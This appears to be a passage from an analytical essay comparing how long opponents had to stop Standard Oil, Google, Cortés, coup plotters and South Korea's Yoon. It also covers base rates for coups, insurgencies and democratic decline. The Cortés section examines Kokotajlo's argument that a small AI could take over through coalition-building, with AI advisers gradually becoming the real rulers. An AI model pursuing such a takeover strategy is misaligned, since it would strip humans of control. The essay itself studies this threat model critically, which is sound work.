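The protesters responded quickly, but Rockefeller had already bought out most of his competitors in Cleveland, who had accepted his offers while the scheme still looked likely to go ahead. Nobody reversed these purchases after the protesters defeated the railway contracts. Historians usually say he bought 22 of his 26 local rivals, while the government alleged in its lawsuit that he gained control of all but three or four of the city's 35 or 40 refineries.

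Pennsylvania's legislators understood the contracts at once, but the date when officials recognised that Standard itself was becoming a monopoly is less certain. It was probably April 1879, when a Pennsylvania grand jury indicted Rockefeller and eight associates for conspiring to monopolise the oil trade. That makes the detection lag about seven years, two years longer than Japan's police took to detect the threat from Aum.

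By 1879 other refiners had little chance left of beating Standard by competing with it. Even the Pennsylvania Railroad, one of the largest companies in the country, had lost money backing a rival pipeline and refining business, which it sold to Standard in 1877. Legislatures and courts, however, had not yet seriously tried to stop Standard.

### Thirty-two years from indictment to break-up

The 1879 indictment achieved little because the oil producers behind it settled with Standard in 1880 and dropped the case.

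| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Dominance to the Sherman Act | About 10 years |
| Sherman Act to the federal suit | 16 years 4 months |
| Federal suit to the Supreme Court's order | 4 years 6 months |
| Dominance to the Supreme Court's order | About 31 years |

In the first of these periods, the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable law. Each state could regulate companies only within its own borders, and Standard operated in many states. Congress acted against railway rebates in 1887, and in 1890 the Sherman Act made it a crime to monopolise, or try to monopolise, trade between the states.

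Ohio sued before the federal government did. Its attorney general, David Watson, found the trust agreement in a book he had bought. He sued in May 1890, and the state's supreme court declared the agreement void in March 1892. The owners then announced that they were dissolving the trust. The federal government later called this a sham, because the trustees had only moved their shares in 64 of the 84 companies they controlled to the other 20, which they, their families and their associates owned.

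The firm's opponent made that accusation, but Standard's own lawyers largely confirmed it. They told the U.S. Supreme Court that the same group of shareholders had owned the whole business since before 1870, and that moving the shares to New Jersey in 1899 had not changed how the companies dealt with one another. They meant this as a defence, since people who already own a business together cannot conspire to combine it. It also means that the 1892 judgment had left the monopoly intact.

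A later attorney general of Ohio accused the firm of contempt in 1897. In January 1899 the owners rewrote the charter of Standard Oil of New Jersey, where the law let one company hold shares in others. They raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged their holdings for its stock. Although Ohio had won its case, the exchange moved control of the business to another state.

Federal prosecutors, meanwhile, hardly knew how to use the Sherman Act. In 1895 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about sugar refiners, that the Act did not cover a monopoly of manufacturing because it was not a monopoly of trade. The Court did not uphold the break-up of a large holding company until 1904, in a case about a company that owned competing railways. In the same years Tarbell, a journalist who had grown up among Pennsylvania's oil producers, published a nineteen-part history of Standard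 in *McClure's Magazine*. She described to a national audience the secret rebates and the scheme of 1872, which was by then thirty years old.

President Theodore Roosevelt's government sued Standard Oil in November 1906. An examiner appointed to collect the evidence took until March 1909 and gathered about 12,000 printed pages. That year a federal court ordered the company broken up, and in 1911 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*.

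### Why the window stayed open

Standard had money, excellent lawyers and friends in politics. Letters published in 1908 showed that it had paid a sitting senator from Ohio. But it had no police or soldiers, and it could not dismiss a judge. When an attempt to stop it failed, its opponents lost time and legal fees, and others could try again with a better law. By contrast, the Germans who failed to stop Hitler in March 1933 did not get another chance, and many went to prison.

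Standard could still have avoided being broken up through a legal argument. Its lawyers pointed out that it had made its important purchases before the federal antitrust law of 1890. They argued that judges could forbid unlawful methods but had to let a company keep the property it had already gained. The government answered that a firm could then use unlawful methods until it controlled a whole industry, give them up, and be "beyond the reach of the law". If the Court had agreed with Standard, opponents' last chance to stop the company would have passed around 1880, ten years before the law existed. Instead, the Court held that a remedy should both forbid the conduct and dissolve the combination.

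Competition also revived before the Court ruled. Standard's share of refining had fallen from about 90% to about 64% by 1911. Drillers struck a huge oil field in Texas in 1901, and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up around it. Texas enforced its own antitrust laws and made it hard for Standard to enter the state, which probably contributed to the decline. The break-up order sped up a decline that had already begun, and it is hard to say how much further Standard's share would have fallen without it.

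### A late remedy that enriched the owners

Critics of the 1911 break-up have a good case. The break-up came far too late for the refiners who had sold out in 1872. Shareholders received stakes in more than thirty successor companies in proportion to their previous holdings, so the new companies had the same owners. They also had mostly separate territories, and at first they had little reason to compete. Rockefeller held about a quarter of the stock, and as the successors' share prices rose sharply, his fortune grew by one estimate from $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913.

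Some of the delay came from disagreement about whether Standard was doing harm. Its lawyers argued that it had grown by lawful competition and had made oil products much cheaper. Kerosene prices had fallen a long way since the 1860s, although how much of the fall was due to Standard is disputed. An official who knew how large the firm was could still doubt that it needed to be stopped.

Opponents did not punish Rockefeller or compensate his victims, but they did end the single ownership of most of the country's oil refining, against the will of the richest man in America. They did this without a war, whereas the Qing government achieved less with 40,000 soldiers at Yong'an.

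### The case against Google

The Sherman Act is still the main American law against monopolies, and its enforcement has not become quicker. In an appeal brief of October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) puts Google's share of American search queries at 80% in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020. Google paid phone makers and browser developers more than $26 billion a year to make its search engine the default, which few people change. The trial judge, Amit Mehta, found that this fed a loop in which more searches gave Google more data, which improved its results and brought in more advertising money, some of which it spent on the next round of payments.

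| | Standard Oil | Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of at least 80% | About 1880 | 2009 or earlier |
| Federal suit | November 1906 | October 2020 |
| Trial court finds a violation | 1909 | August 2024 |
| Trial court's remedy | 1909 | September 2025, final judgment in December |
| Dominance to suit | About 26 years | At least 11 years |
| Suit to the end of appeals | 4 years 6 months | More than 6 years so far |

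The government sued Google sooner than it had sued Standard, partly because Congress had already written the law, but the court proceedings have been slower. The loop kept running during the case, and some competitors did not last as long as the lawsuit. Neeva, a search engine with its own index of the web, shut down within four years of launching.

Judge Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly, and he announced the remedies thirteen months later (Fortune, 2025). He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors, including makers of AI chatbots. Google must also supply them with search results and advertisements for five years. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also let it keep paying for default status, because he feared that a ban might hurt the companies that receive the money. In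 September 2026 another judge declined to break up Google's advertising business after a separate finding of illegal monopoly. Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both courts found serious offences but left the company its competitive weapons. Vaheesan works for an institute that filed briefs against Google, but the record supports the complaint that break-ups are now rare. American enforcers have lost all three of their recent attempts to split up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

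In early December 2026 the search case was still on appeal. Google was asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing much as Standard did that it had merely competed on the merits. The federal government and the states were asking for the payment ban but had accepted the ruling on Chrome. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The remedies had started slowly. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes an order of 7 May in which Judge Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing because it was still months away.

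Chatbots may weaken Google's dominance as Texan oil weakened Standard's. Judge Mehta gave this as one reason for restraint, since AI companies have more money to compete with than older search engines had. Searches on Apple's Safari browser fell in 2025 for the first time in 22 years, according to Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies*. The same group, which campaigns for stronger remedies, fears that Google will use a long appeal to shut rivals out of the distribution of AI products, as it did with search. The U.S. Department of Justice similarly warns that "a competitive window may close" if Google can spend its monopoly profits on keeping newcomers out. Judge Mehta has said he will reconsider the payment ban if competition does not recover.

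## Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521

In February 1519 Hernán Cortés, a Spanish settler in Cuba, sailed for the American mainland with about 500 soldiers. Two and a half years later he and his native allies had destroyed Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire, where Mexico City now stands. Perhaps 200,000 people lived in the island city, and its people, the Mexica, led an empire of several million. The conquest was by far the fastest of the six rises, and people who think a small AI could take over the world often cite it.

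| Date | Event | Spaniards with Cortés | Native allies with him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 1519 | He lands near present-day Veracruz | About 500 | None |
| 16 August 1519 | He marches inland | 315, with 150 left on the coast | Several hundred |
| September 1519 | He fights the state of Tlaxcala, then allies with it | About 300 | About 700 during the fighting |
| 8 November 1519 | He enters Tenochtitlan | About 300 | Probably a few thousand |
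| Late May 1520 | He defeats a Spanish army sent to arrest him | 250 before the battle, over 1,000 after it | Few |
| 30 June 1520 | He flees Tenochtitlan | 1,000–2,000 | 3,000–12,000 |
| 7 July 1520 | He escapes another army at Otumba | About 600 | About 800 |
| Autumn 1520 | He attacks the empire's eastern towns | About 200 on one expedition | About 30,000 on the same expedition |
| 26 May 1521 | The siege of Tenochtitlan begins | About 1,000 | 50,000–200,000 |
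| 13 August 1521 | The city falls | | |

Several of the early figures come from the *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* (1520). Cortés wrote it to persuade his king to forgive his disobedience, and he exaggerated. For example, he claimed that more than 100,000 Tlaxcalans had surrounded his men for a day without hurting any of them.

On these figures, his combined force doubled every three to four months on average between the landing and the siege. It grew in jumps because whole city-states changed sides at once, and they could change back.

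### The governor of Cuba

Cortés had permission to explore the coast and bring back captives, but not to conquer or settle, according to *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994). In July 1519 he sent a ship to Spain with a report for the king, bypassing Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. Four of his men planned to steal a boat and warn Velázquez in time for him to intercept it. Cortés discovered the plot, punished the men and ran his remaining ships aground so that nobody else could leave.

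Velázquez found out anyway, but failed to catch the ship. He then prepared an army under Pánfilo de Narváez, with 800 foot soldiers, 80 horses and at least ten cannon. It landed in the spring of 1520, about nine months after Cortés's ship had left for Spain. The royal court in Santo Domingo, fearing that the quarrel would harm the king's interests, had sent a judge to stop the army from sailing. Narváez arrested the judge. He also told Moctezuma, the ruler of the Mexica, that he would free him, capture Cortés and leave the country.

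Cortés attacked with 250 men, took Narváez by surprise and won. Most of the defeated soldiers joined him, which more than doubled the number of Spaniards under his command. Narváez's expedition had also brought smallpox to Mexico. It was Velázquez's one serious attempt to stop Cortés, and he did not send a second army.

### What the Mexica knew

Spanish ships had explored the coast in 1517 and 1518 but sailed away, so the best date for the first signal is the landing of April 1519. Moctezuma's officials reported on the newcomers from the start. By September his envoys were offering Cortés a yearly tribute of gold, slaves and cotton cloth if he stayed away. Moctezuma evidently wanted to keep him out, but did not attack. He knew roughly where the Spaniards were and how many had come. He probably knew much less about the Caribbean islands, where Spanish violence and disease had nearly wiped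 out the native population within thirty years.

The Tlaxcalans did attack, and at first they fought Cortés hard. Some of his soldiers called him a madman and talked of returning to the coast without him. Moctezuma's envoys were in the Spanish camp during the war, but an alliance between the Tlaxcalans and the Mexica was hardly possible. They were old enemies, and the Mexica had cut the Tlaxcalans off from supplies of salt and cotton. Each warned Cortés not to trust the other, and he wrote that he was pleased to see them so divided. The Tlaxcalans then made peace and became his most important allies.

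In November 1519, the Mexica could have trapped Cortés on the causeways leading to the city, when he had only about 300 Spaniards. Moctezuma received him instead. By Cortés's account, Moctezuma submitted to the king of Spain, and within a week Cortés took him hostage and began to rule through him. The historian Matthew Restall rejects much of this story. He told Publishers Weekly (*Questioning the Conquest*, 2017) that many supposed facts about the meeting were invented at the time or soon after.

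The date Cortés seized power depends on this dispute. If he really governed through Moctezuma, he seized it less than seven months after landing. If the surrender is a fiction, he spent the winter as a dangerous guest, at some point holding a royal hostage, and seized power only in August 1521. The later date is safer because the Mexica drove him out between the two dates.

### The defeat of 1520

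While Cortés was fighting Narváez, the Spaniards he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. According to Cortés's account, reproduced in *Cortés Learns of Revolt in Tenochtitlan* (Fitch, 2004), he received a message that the Mexica were attacking the garrison from all sides and had set fire to it in many places.

Cortés went back with his enlarged army, and the Mexica trapped him as well. They removed the bridges on the causeways and told him that if they didn't kill him, hunger would. Moctezuma died during the fighting. Cortés said a stone from the crowd killed him, but others said the Spaniards did. Cortés broke out on the night of 30 June. He admitted to losing 150 Spaniards and more than 2,000 allies, but later estimates of the Spanish dead range from 800 to 1,200.

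The survivors had 24 horses, all exhausted, and nearly every man was wounded. A week later a large army surrounded them near Otumba. "We thought it certain that our last day was come", Cortés wrote. They escaped after killing one of the enemy's commanders.

Cortés was still in danger as he headed for Tlaxcala, and he feared that the Tlaxcalans would kill his weakened force to regain their independence. They took him in, though at first they made him pay for food in gold. The Mexica then tried to unite the native states against the Spaniards. McCaa describes how Maxixcatzin, a Tlaxcalan lord, persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés. If he had failed, the conquest would probably have ended there, at least for Cortés.

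Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out, died of it around the beginning of December, after eighty days as ruler. New Mexica rulers normally raided subject towns to make them obey, but Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do so. Cortés won the towns over one by one, often by diplomacy.

In May 1521 Cortés surrounded the city, using thirteen small warships that his men had built for the lake. On 30 June the Mexica routed a Spanish attack, captured dozens of men and sacrificed them within sight of their comrades, but the victory didn't break the siege. Cortés describes the sacrifice in the American Historical Association's *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards*.

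The Mexica's last good chance of stopping him was probably between the flight from the city and Cuitlahuac's death. Counting to early December 1520, their time divides as follows:

| Interval | From and to | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Landing to the uprising | 13 months |
| Response time | Uprising to the expulsion of the Spaniards | 6 weeks |
| Usable window | Expulsion to Cuitlahuac's death | 5 months |
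| Opposition window | Landing to Cuitlahuac's death | 19½ months |

If Moctezuma's offer of tribute counts as recognition of the threat, the detection lag shrinks to about five months and the response time grows by eight months. If the point of no return is set later, such as at the start of the siege, the usable window grows by almost six months. In either case, the Mexica had time to act effectively, and they did, but they let several hundred Spaniards escape.

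### Kokotajlo's argument

In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo used Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque to argue against a common assumption about AI. The assumption, roughly as he described it, is that an AI would start in a laboratory with almost no resources, so it would need godlike abilities to become stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors had no such abilities. Their guns were slow to reload, and they fought mostly with swords.

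In his original essay, Kokotajlo stresses that the conquerors had only a modest edge in technology and cunning, controlled a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. He doubts that equipment alone explains their success. If Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country better. Kokotajlo guesses that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before.

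In the talk, Kokotajlo treated conquest as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror persuades some people to obey him, uses them to win a battle, and gains more followers from the victory. The conqueror never has to be stronger than all his opponents at once. Kokotajlo suggested that in an AI takeover, both sides in a war might be human, with AI advisers guiding the winners and gradually becoming the real rulers.

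### Disease

Readers objected at once that disease had contributed more to the conquest than Spanish skill. Kokotajlo credited Matthew Barnett and another reader with this objection, and added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He later read three long histories and withdrew the caveat.

He answered that Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men, without help from plague or civil war. He added that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, including Maxixcatzin. Even if an epidemic had cut the Aztec empire's strength by 90%, he argued, the empire would still have been vastly stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. Barnett replied that a society that loses so many people may fall apart rather than simply become a tenth as strong.

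McCaa rejects both the old claim that the smallpox epidemic of 1520 killed half the population and a recent claim that it was mild. He thinks the true toll lies somewhere in between, and one of Cortés's soldiers put it at more than a quarter. The timing matters more than the exact toll. Smallpox arrived after Cortés had won over Tlaxcala and entered Tenochtitlan, so it can't explain either success, but it does help to explain why the Mexica failed to follow up their victory.

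In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo estimated that without smallpox Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%. One of his reasons is that Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, but that claim relies on the story of Moctezuma's submission, which Restall disputes. Kokotajlo's caveat about disorder was sensible, and he should have kept it. Disease was only part of the disorder, since Tlaxcala and the Mexica had been at war long before 1519.

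### Allies, empires and chosen examples

The objection about allies is harder to answer. According to *Montezuma's Restless Ghost* in Shepherd Express, Restall concludes that Spain could not have overpowered the American empires without large numbers of native allies, who hoped to use the Spaniards in their own struggles. HistoryNet reports that he calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was lucky enough to survive a civil war among native peoples. Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. He takes this as support for his diplomatic model, and it does fit, but it weakens the claim that a small force conquered a large one. By 1521 tens of thousands of people who hated the Mexica were attacking them, and a small force with steel weapons and warships had joined in. The Spaniards ended up in control partly because they later broke their treaties with those allies.

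Cortés also had support beyond his own 500 men. The Caribbean colonies supplied the ships, horses and guns, as well as Narváez's soldiers, though Kokotajlo is right that most of Spain took no part in the war and that Cortés spent some of it fighting other Spaniards. Kokotajlo grants that claiming to speak for a great king may have been crucial in getting Cortés an audience. An AI acting alone would have no king to invoke, though it might have copies of itself or human backers.

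Some also dispute that the technological advantage was modest. The Spanish brought technologies that were old in Europe but new to the Mexica, including steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships. From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the most useful, ahead of steel armour and well ahead of guns, and thought the ships on the lake might have been necessary for victory.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only convenient examples. He chose Albuquerque after predicting that other conquests of the same kind must have happened around that time, and he argues that three such successes from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence. When someone asked about failures, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Those parties are weak evidence of how often defenders won. A better example of a successful defense is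 the Spanish expedition of 1517, which Maya warriors drove off after killing dozens of its men. The Maya had no single capital to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

The conquest still supports a narrower claim, that a small group of outsiders can come to dominate a society of millions within a few years if that society is already divided and the outsiders can assemble a coalition from its factions. This refutes the assumption that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined, but it doesn't establish that a small advantage is usually enough.

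### Two years against people who had never seen it before

One reader objected that the Spaniards had not really conquered Mexico by 1521, because native rulers kept running most of the country for years afterwards. Kokotajlo replied in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that the important date is when people lose any realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences take a century to arrive, and he made the same point about AI takeover. By that measure the Mexica had less than two years to stop Cortés, or a little over two if they lost their chance only when the siege began.

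The Mexica learned quickly, but mostly by losing battles. According to Kokotajlo, they did not know at first how the Spaniards fought at night or what cannon could do, and they never fully mastered using long pikes against cavalry. He thinks they would probably have crushed Cortés, and much larger invasions too, if they had been able to watch the Spaniards in the Caribbean for twenty years beforehand. This is speculation, but it fits the events of 1520, when the Mexica nearly destroyed Cortés's force within weeks of deciding to fight.

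The Spaniards could pass on what they had learned. Before Pizarro invaded Peru in 1532, he asked Cortés for advice. The Incas had heard nothing about the fall of Tenochtitlan eleven years earlier, and their emperor came to meet Pizarro with unarmed attendants.

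## How long such attempts usually last, and how often they fail

Studying only the attempts that succeeded, an error called selection on success, hides how often and how early opponents stopped the others. Few people have heard of the Spanish expedition that Maya warriors drove off in 1517, for example, because it failed. Someone who knows only the famous conquests and revolutions could conclude that opponents hardly ever stop anyone.

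Suppose 100 small movements each set out to take over a country. The police break up 95 of them within about a year by arresting their leaders. The other five survive similar arrests and win after fourteen years. A historian who studies only the five winners will find that arrests failed every time, though they worked in 95 cases out of 100. She will also think that a bid for power lasts fourteen years, when the average for all 100 is under two years.

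Now suppose the police had stopped only 20 of the 100. Each of the 80 winners could have the same history of arrests and the same fourteen-year rise to power. Studying only the winners therefore can't show whether a movement is easy or hard to stop. That requires counting the failures too, as political scientists have done for coups, insurgencies, protest campaigns and periods of democratic decline.

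### Coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. After merging and checking 14 earlier lists, they found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. A later study, *coups and regimes*, counts 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful.

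The success rate of one half reflects the plotters' judgement about when to act as well as the government's defences. Plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death, so few try without some assurance of success, and attempts occur in only about 4% of country-years. Attempts became rarer after the 1960s but no less successful, and 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded, which fits the idea that plotters wait for good odds.

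Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression. This also excludes the attempts that opponents stopped earliest. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center includes them. For 1945 to early 2026, it lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed ones and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Counting the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%. If another 500 plots went unrecorded, the rate would be 28%.

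Researchers disagree even on the number of coups. In two recent revisions, the Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from another dataset.

None of these lists records how long the plotters prepared. The visible part of a coup usually takes hours or days. In 1991, for example, Soviet plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, which counts as a failure under the seven-day rule. Coups can be this quick because the plotters already command soldiers or hold office, so they don't have to spend years recruiting a following the way Lenin and Hitler did.

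### Insurgencies and mass campaigns

People who start outside the state usually need much longer. Connable and Libicki of RAND, an American research organisation, analysed 89 insurgencies in *How Insurgencies End* (2010) and found a median length of ten years. Those that reached a clear turning point at about ten years typically continued until year sixteen. An insurgency could effectively be over several years before either side realised who had won.

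In an earlier essay on the same 89 cases, Libicki counted 28 government victories, 26 insurgent victories, 19 mixed outcomes and 16 conflicts still going on. The longer an insurgency lasted, the more likely the government was to win, although the link was weak. The loss of foreign help was more strongly linked to the outcome. In decided conflicts, insurgents with a state sponsor won about two for every one they lost, while those whose sponsor withdrew completely won one for every four they lost. This is a correlation, and sponsors may abandon groups that are already losing, but it suggests that cutting off a rising group's resources can work even late in a conflict.

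A second RAND study, *Paths to Victory* by Paul and colleagues (2013), examined 71 insurgencies that began and ended between the Second World War and 2010. They excluded 12 because the outcome was unclear or because they thought the government was bound to lose, as in some wars to keep colonies. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59. After a government adopted effective methods, the war lasted about six more years on average.

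Both studies probably miss the easiest government victories. Libicki began with Fearon and Laitin's list of civil wars, as Fabius Maximus' *A look at the history of victories over insurgents* (2010) explains, and that list includes only wars with at least 1,000 deaths. It therefore leaves out cases where the police arrested a dozen would-be guerrillas before their first ambush.

Success is rarer in studies that include weaker groups. In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Jones and Libicki looked at 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the 268 that had ended for reasons other than splintering, about 10% had achieved their goals. Police and intelligence work had ended 40%, and 43% had moved into ordinary politics. Most of these groups were far weaker than the ones in the insurgency studies, and many wanted something less than control of a country.

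Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each had at least 1,000 participants and a goal such as bringing down a government, expelling an occupier or seceding. A campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By this test, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average, and the violent ones about nine.

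| Sample | Period | Cases | Typical length | Challengers who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts, Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | Hours or days once visible | 50% |
| Coups, attempts and conspiracies, Cline Center | 1945–2026 | 1,161 | Hours or days once visible | 41% |
| Insurgencies, Connable and Libicki | Since 1945 | 89, of which 73 had ended | 10 years | 36% of those that had ended |
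| Insurgencies, Paul and colleagues | 1944–2010 | 59 | About 10 years | 53% |
| Violent campaigns, Chenoweth and Stephan | 1900–2006 | About 220 | About 9 years | 26% |
| Nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth and Stephan | 1900–2006 | About 100 | About 3 years | 53% |

The two insurgency studies differ mainly because Paul and colleagues left out unclear outcomes. If Libicki's 19 mixed cases are also left out, insurgents won 48% of the rest.

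These rates can also change as opponents learn. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and only 8% of violent ones. She attributes this partly to smarter repression by governments and weaker organisation among protesters, who could now gather large crowds through social media without first building a movement.

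Chenoweth is also known for the "3.5% rule", the observation that no government had survived a campaign in which 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. Chenoweth later identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011. A movement that grew from 0.1% of the population to 3.5% would need log₂(35), or about five, doublings. But opponents can't use the rule to work out how much time they have left, because most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%.

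### Democratic decline

Elected leaders can also gain great power by gradually weakening courts, newspapers and elections. The V-Dem Institute tracks this with yearly scores between 0 and 1, based largely on the judgements of thousands of country experts. It counts a decline as an episode of "autocratisation" only if a country's score on its electoral democracy index falls by at least 0.1 in total. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* found 45 countries in such an episode at the end of 2024. Of these, 27 had been democracies when their decline began, and only nine of those still were.

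By that count, two thirds of the affected democracies had already broken down. But in *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Nord and colleagues found that 52% of all episodes since 1900 had turned into what they call U-turns, in which democracy soon began to recover. Over the last thirty years, 73% did. About 90% of the U-turns restored democracy to at least its earlier level.

These findings are compatible because a country can stop being a democracy and later recover, as has often happened. But the recent figure comes from decades in which powerful countries often rewarded democracy, and it may not hold if they stop. The yearly scores also track gradual changes better than sudden ones.

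### How a ruler's opponents run out of time

All of these studies record whether an attempt succeeded, but not how the chance of stopping it changed over time. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, comes closest to measuring how that chance shrinks. He counted 303 authoritarian leaders who had lost office by unconstitutional means since 1946. Coups removed 205 of them (68%) and popular uprisings only 32, so the people most able to remove a dictator were usually his own generals and ministers.

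In Svolik's model, a dictator shares power with a group of allies but keeps trying to take more of it, for example by giving his relatives command of key regiments. His allies can threaten a coup to deter him. But they see only some of what he does, and they would suffer badly if a coup failed. Each time he takes more power without being stopped, a coup becomes less likely to succeed.

A simplified calculation shows how this can end. Call the chance that a coup succeeds *p*, what the allies gain from success *G*, and what they lose from failure *L*. A coup is worth attempting only if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means:

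**p > L ÷ (G + L)**

If a dictator's allies would lose three times as much from a failed coup as they would gain from a successful one, they need better than a 75% chance of success to make it worthwhile. Suppose their chance starts at 90% and falls by five percentage points each time the dictator takes more power unpunished. After three such moves it is 75%, and they would only break even on average. After a fourth, they would expect to lose more than they gain, and the dictator knows this, though none of the four moves had to look serious enough to justify a coup.

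Svolik calls the period when allies can still credibly threaten the ruler "contested autocracy" and the period after it "established autocracy". Svolik's model predicts that a ruler's risk of removal by coup falls the longer he stays in office, because he is more likely to have become established. Svolik found this pattern in the data. Most dictators who fall to a coup do so fairly early, and the few who survive the early years often stay until they die.

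The same pattern could appear even if no ruler ever became safer. If half of new rulers were weak and faced a 20% risk of a coup every year, while the other half were strong and faced 2%, the average risk in the first year would be 11%. After ten years, coups would have removed almost nine in ten of the weak rulers but fewer than two in ten of the strong ones, so the average risk among the survivors would have fallen to about 4%.

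So part of the decline may come from coups removing weak rulers. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* has the same problem. It reports that leaders who extend their power from within office, in a "self-coup", last about another 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.4 for those who come to power by coup. Extending their power may keep them in office longer, but leaders who manage it were probably strong already. Svolik's mechanism is still plausible, because dictators do the things it describes. Hitler, for example, removed his rivals step by step in his first eighteen months. But the falling risk doesn't show precisely how fast a given ruler's opponents lose their chance to stop him.

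### Six hours in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. He was in a bitter dispute with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, and accused it of working against the state.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on live television |
| About 22:50 | Police begin to block the gates of the National Assembly |
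| About 23:05–23:35 | They let lawmakers in again for half an hour |
| About 23:25 | The martial law commander bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| About 23:50 | Helicopters land special forces in the Assembly's grounds |
| About 00:35 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 01:01 | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law |
| About 04:30 | The cabinet lifts it |

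The vote came a little over two and a half hours after the declaration, which few people knew about in advance. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the declaration, and that several later testified that he had simply told them what he was going to do.

Such a short time was enough because the opponents already had a way to act. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demands it, so opponents could end it by assembling 151 of the 300 members, without raising an army or waiting for a court. Some lawmakers climbed the fence to get in, and aides piled up furniture to slow the soldiers. In a live broadcast from his car, opposition leader Lee Jae-myung called on citizens to come to the Assembly, and thousands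 did. Lee, now president, credited the protesters on the second anniversary with helping to end the decree, according to The Korea Times' *Lee pledges to open better future, build greater country* (2026).

The vote also changed what the soldiers could expect. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup depends on coordination within the security forces, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Officers can't easily tell whether it will work, and picking the losing side is extremely dangerous, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Because the unanimous vote was on live television, every officer could see at the same time that obeying Yoon had become the riskier choice. The troops withdrew soon afterwards.

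Luck also helped. The helicopters arrived about forty minutes late because officers responsible for Seoul's airspace at first refused to let them through. If the soldiers had landed at 23:10, fewer lawmakers might have reached the chamber. But the delay may have mattered less than this suggests, since many soldiers were plainly reluctant to use force and might have hesitated just as long if they had arrived earlier.

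The episode lasted six hours, counting from the declaration. But opposition politicians had been warning in public since August 2024 that the government was preparing martial law, which the president's office dismissed as a conspiracy theory. Counting from those warnings, opponents had more than three months. They could not have removed Yoon on a suspicion, but they had thought about what they would do, and on the night of the declaration they understood almost immediately what was happening.

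In October 2024 North Korea complained that South Korean drones had flown over its capital, another sign that outsiders could not interpret. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced Yoon's sentence for those flights from 30 years to 23. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, also received 23 years. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the flights were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

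Removing and punishing those responsible has taken much longer than stopping them. The Assembly impeached Yoon within eleven days, but his guards resisted the first attempt to arrest him, and the Constitutional Court did not remove him from office until April 2025. A court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection on 19 February 2026. He is appealing, prosecutors want the death penalty, and the verdict is due on 26 January 2027 (Hwang, 2026, *Two years after martial law*). A separate seven-year sentence, for offences that included obstructing his arrest, became final in July 2026.

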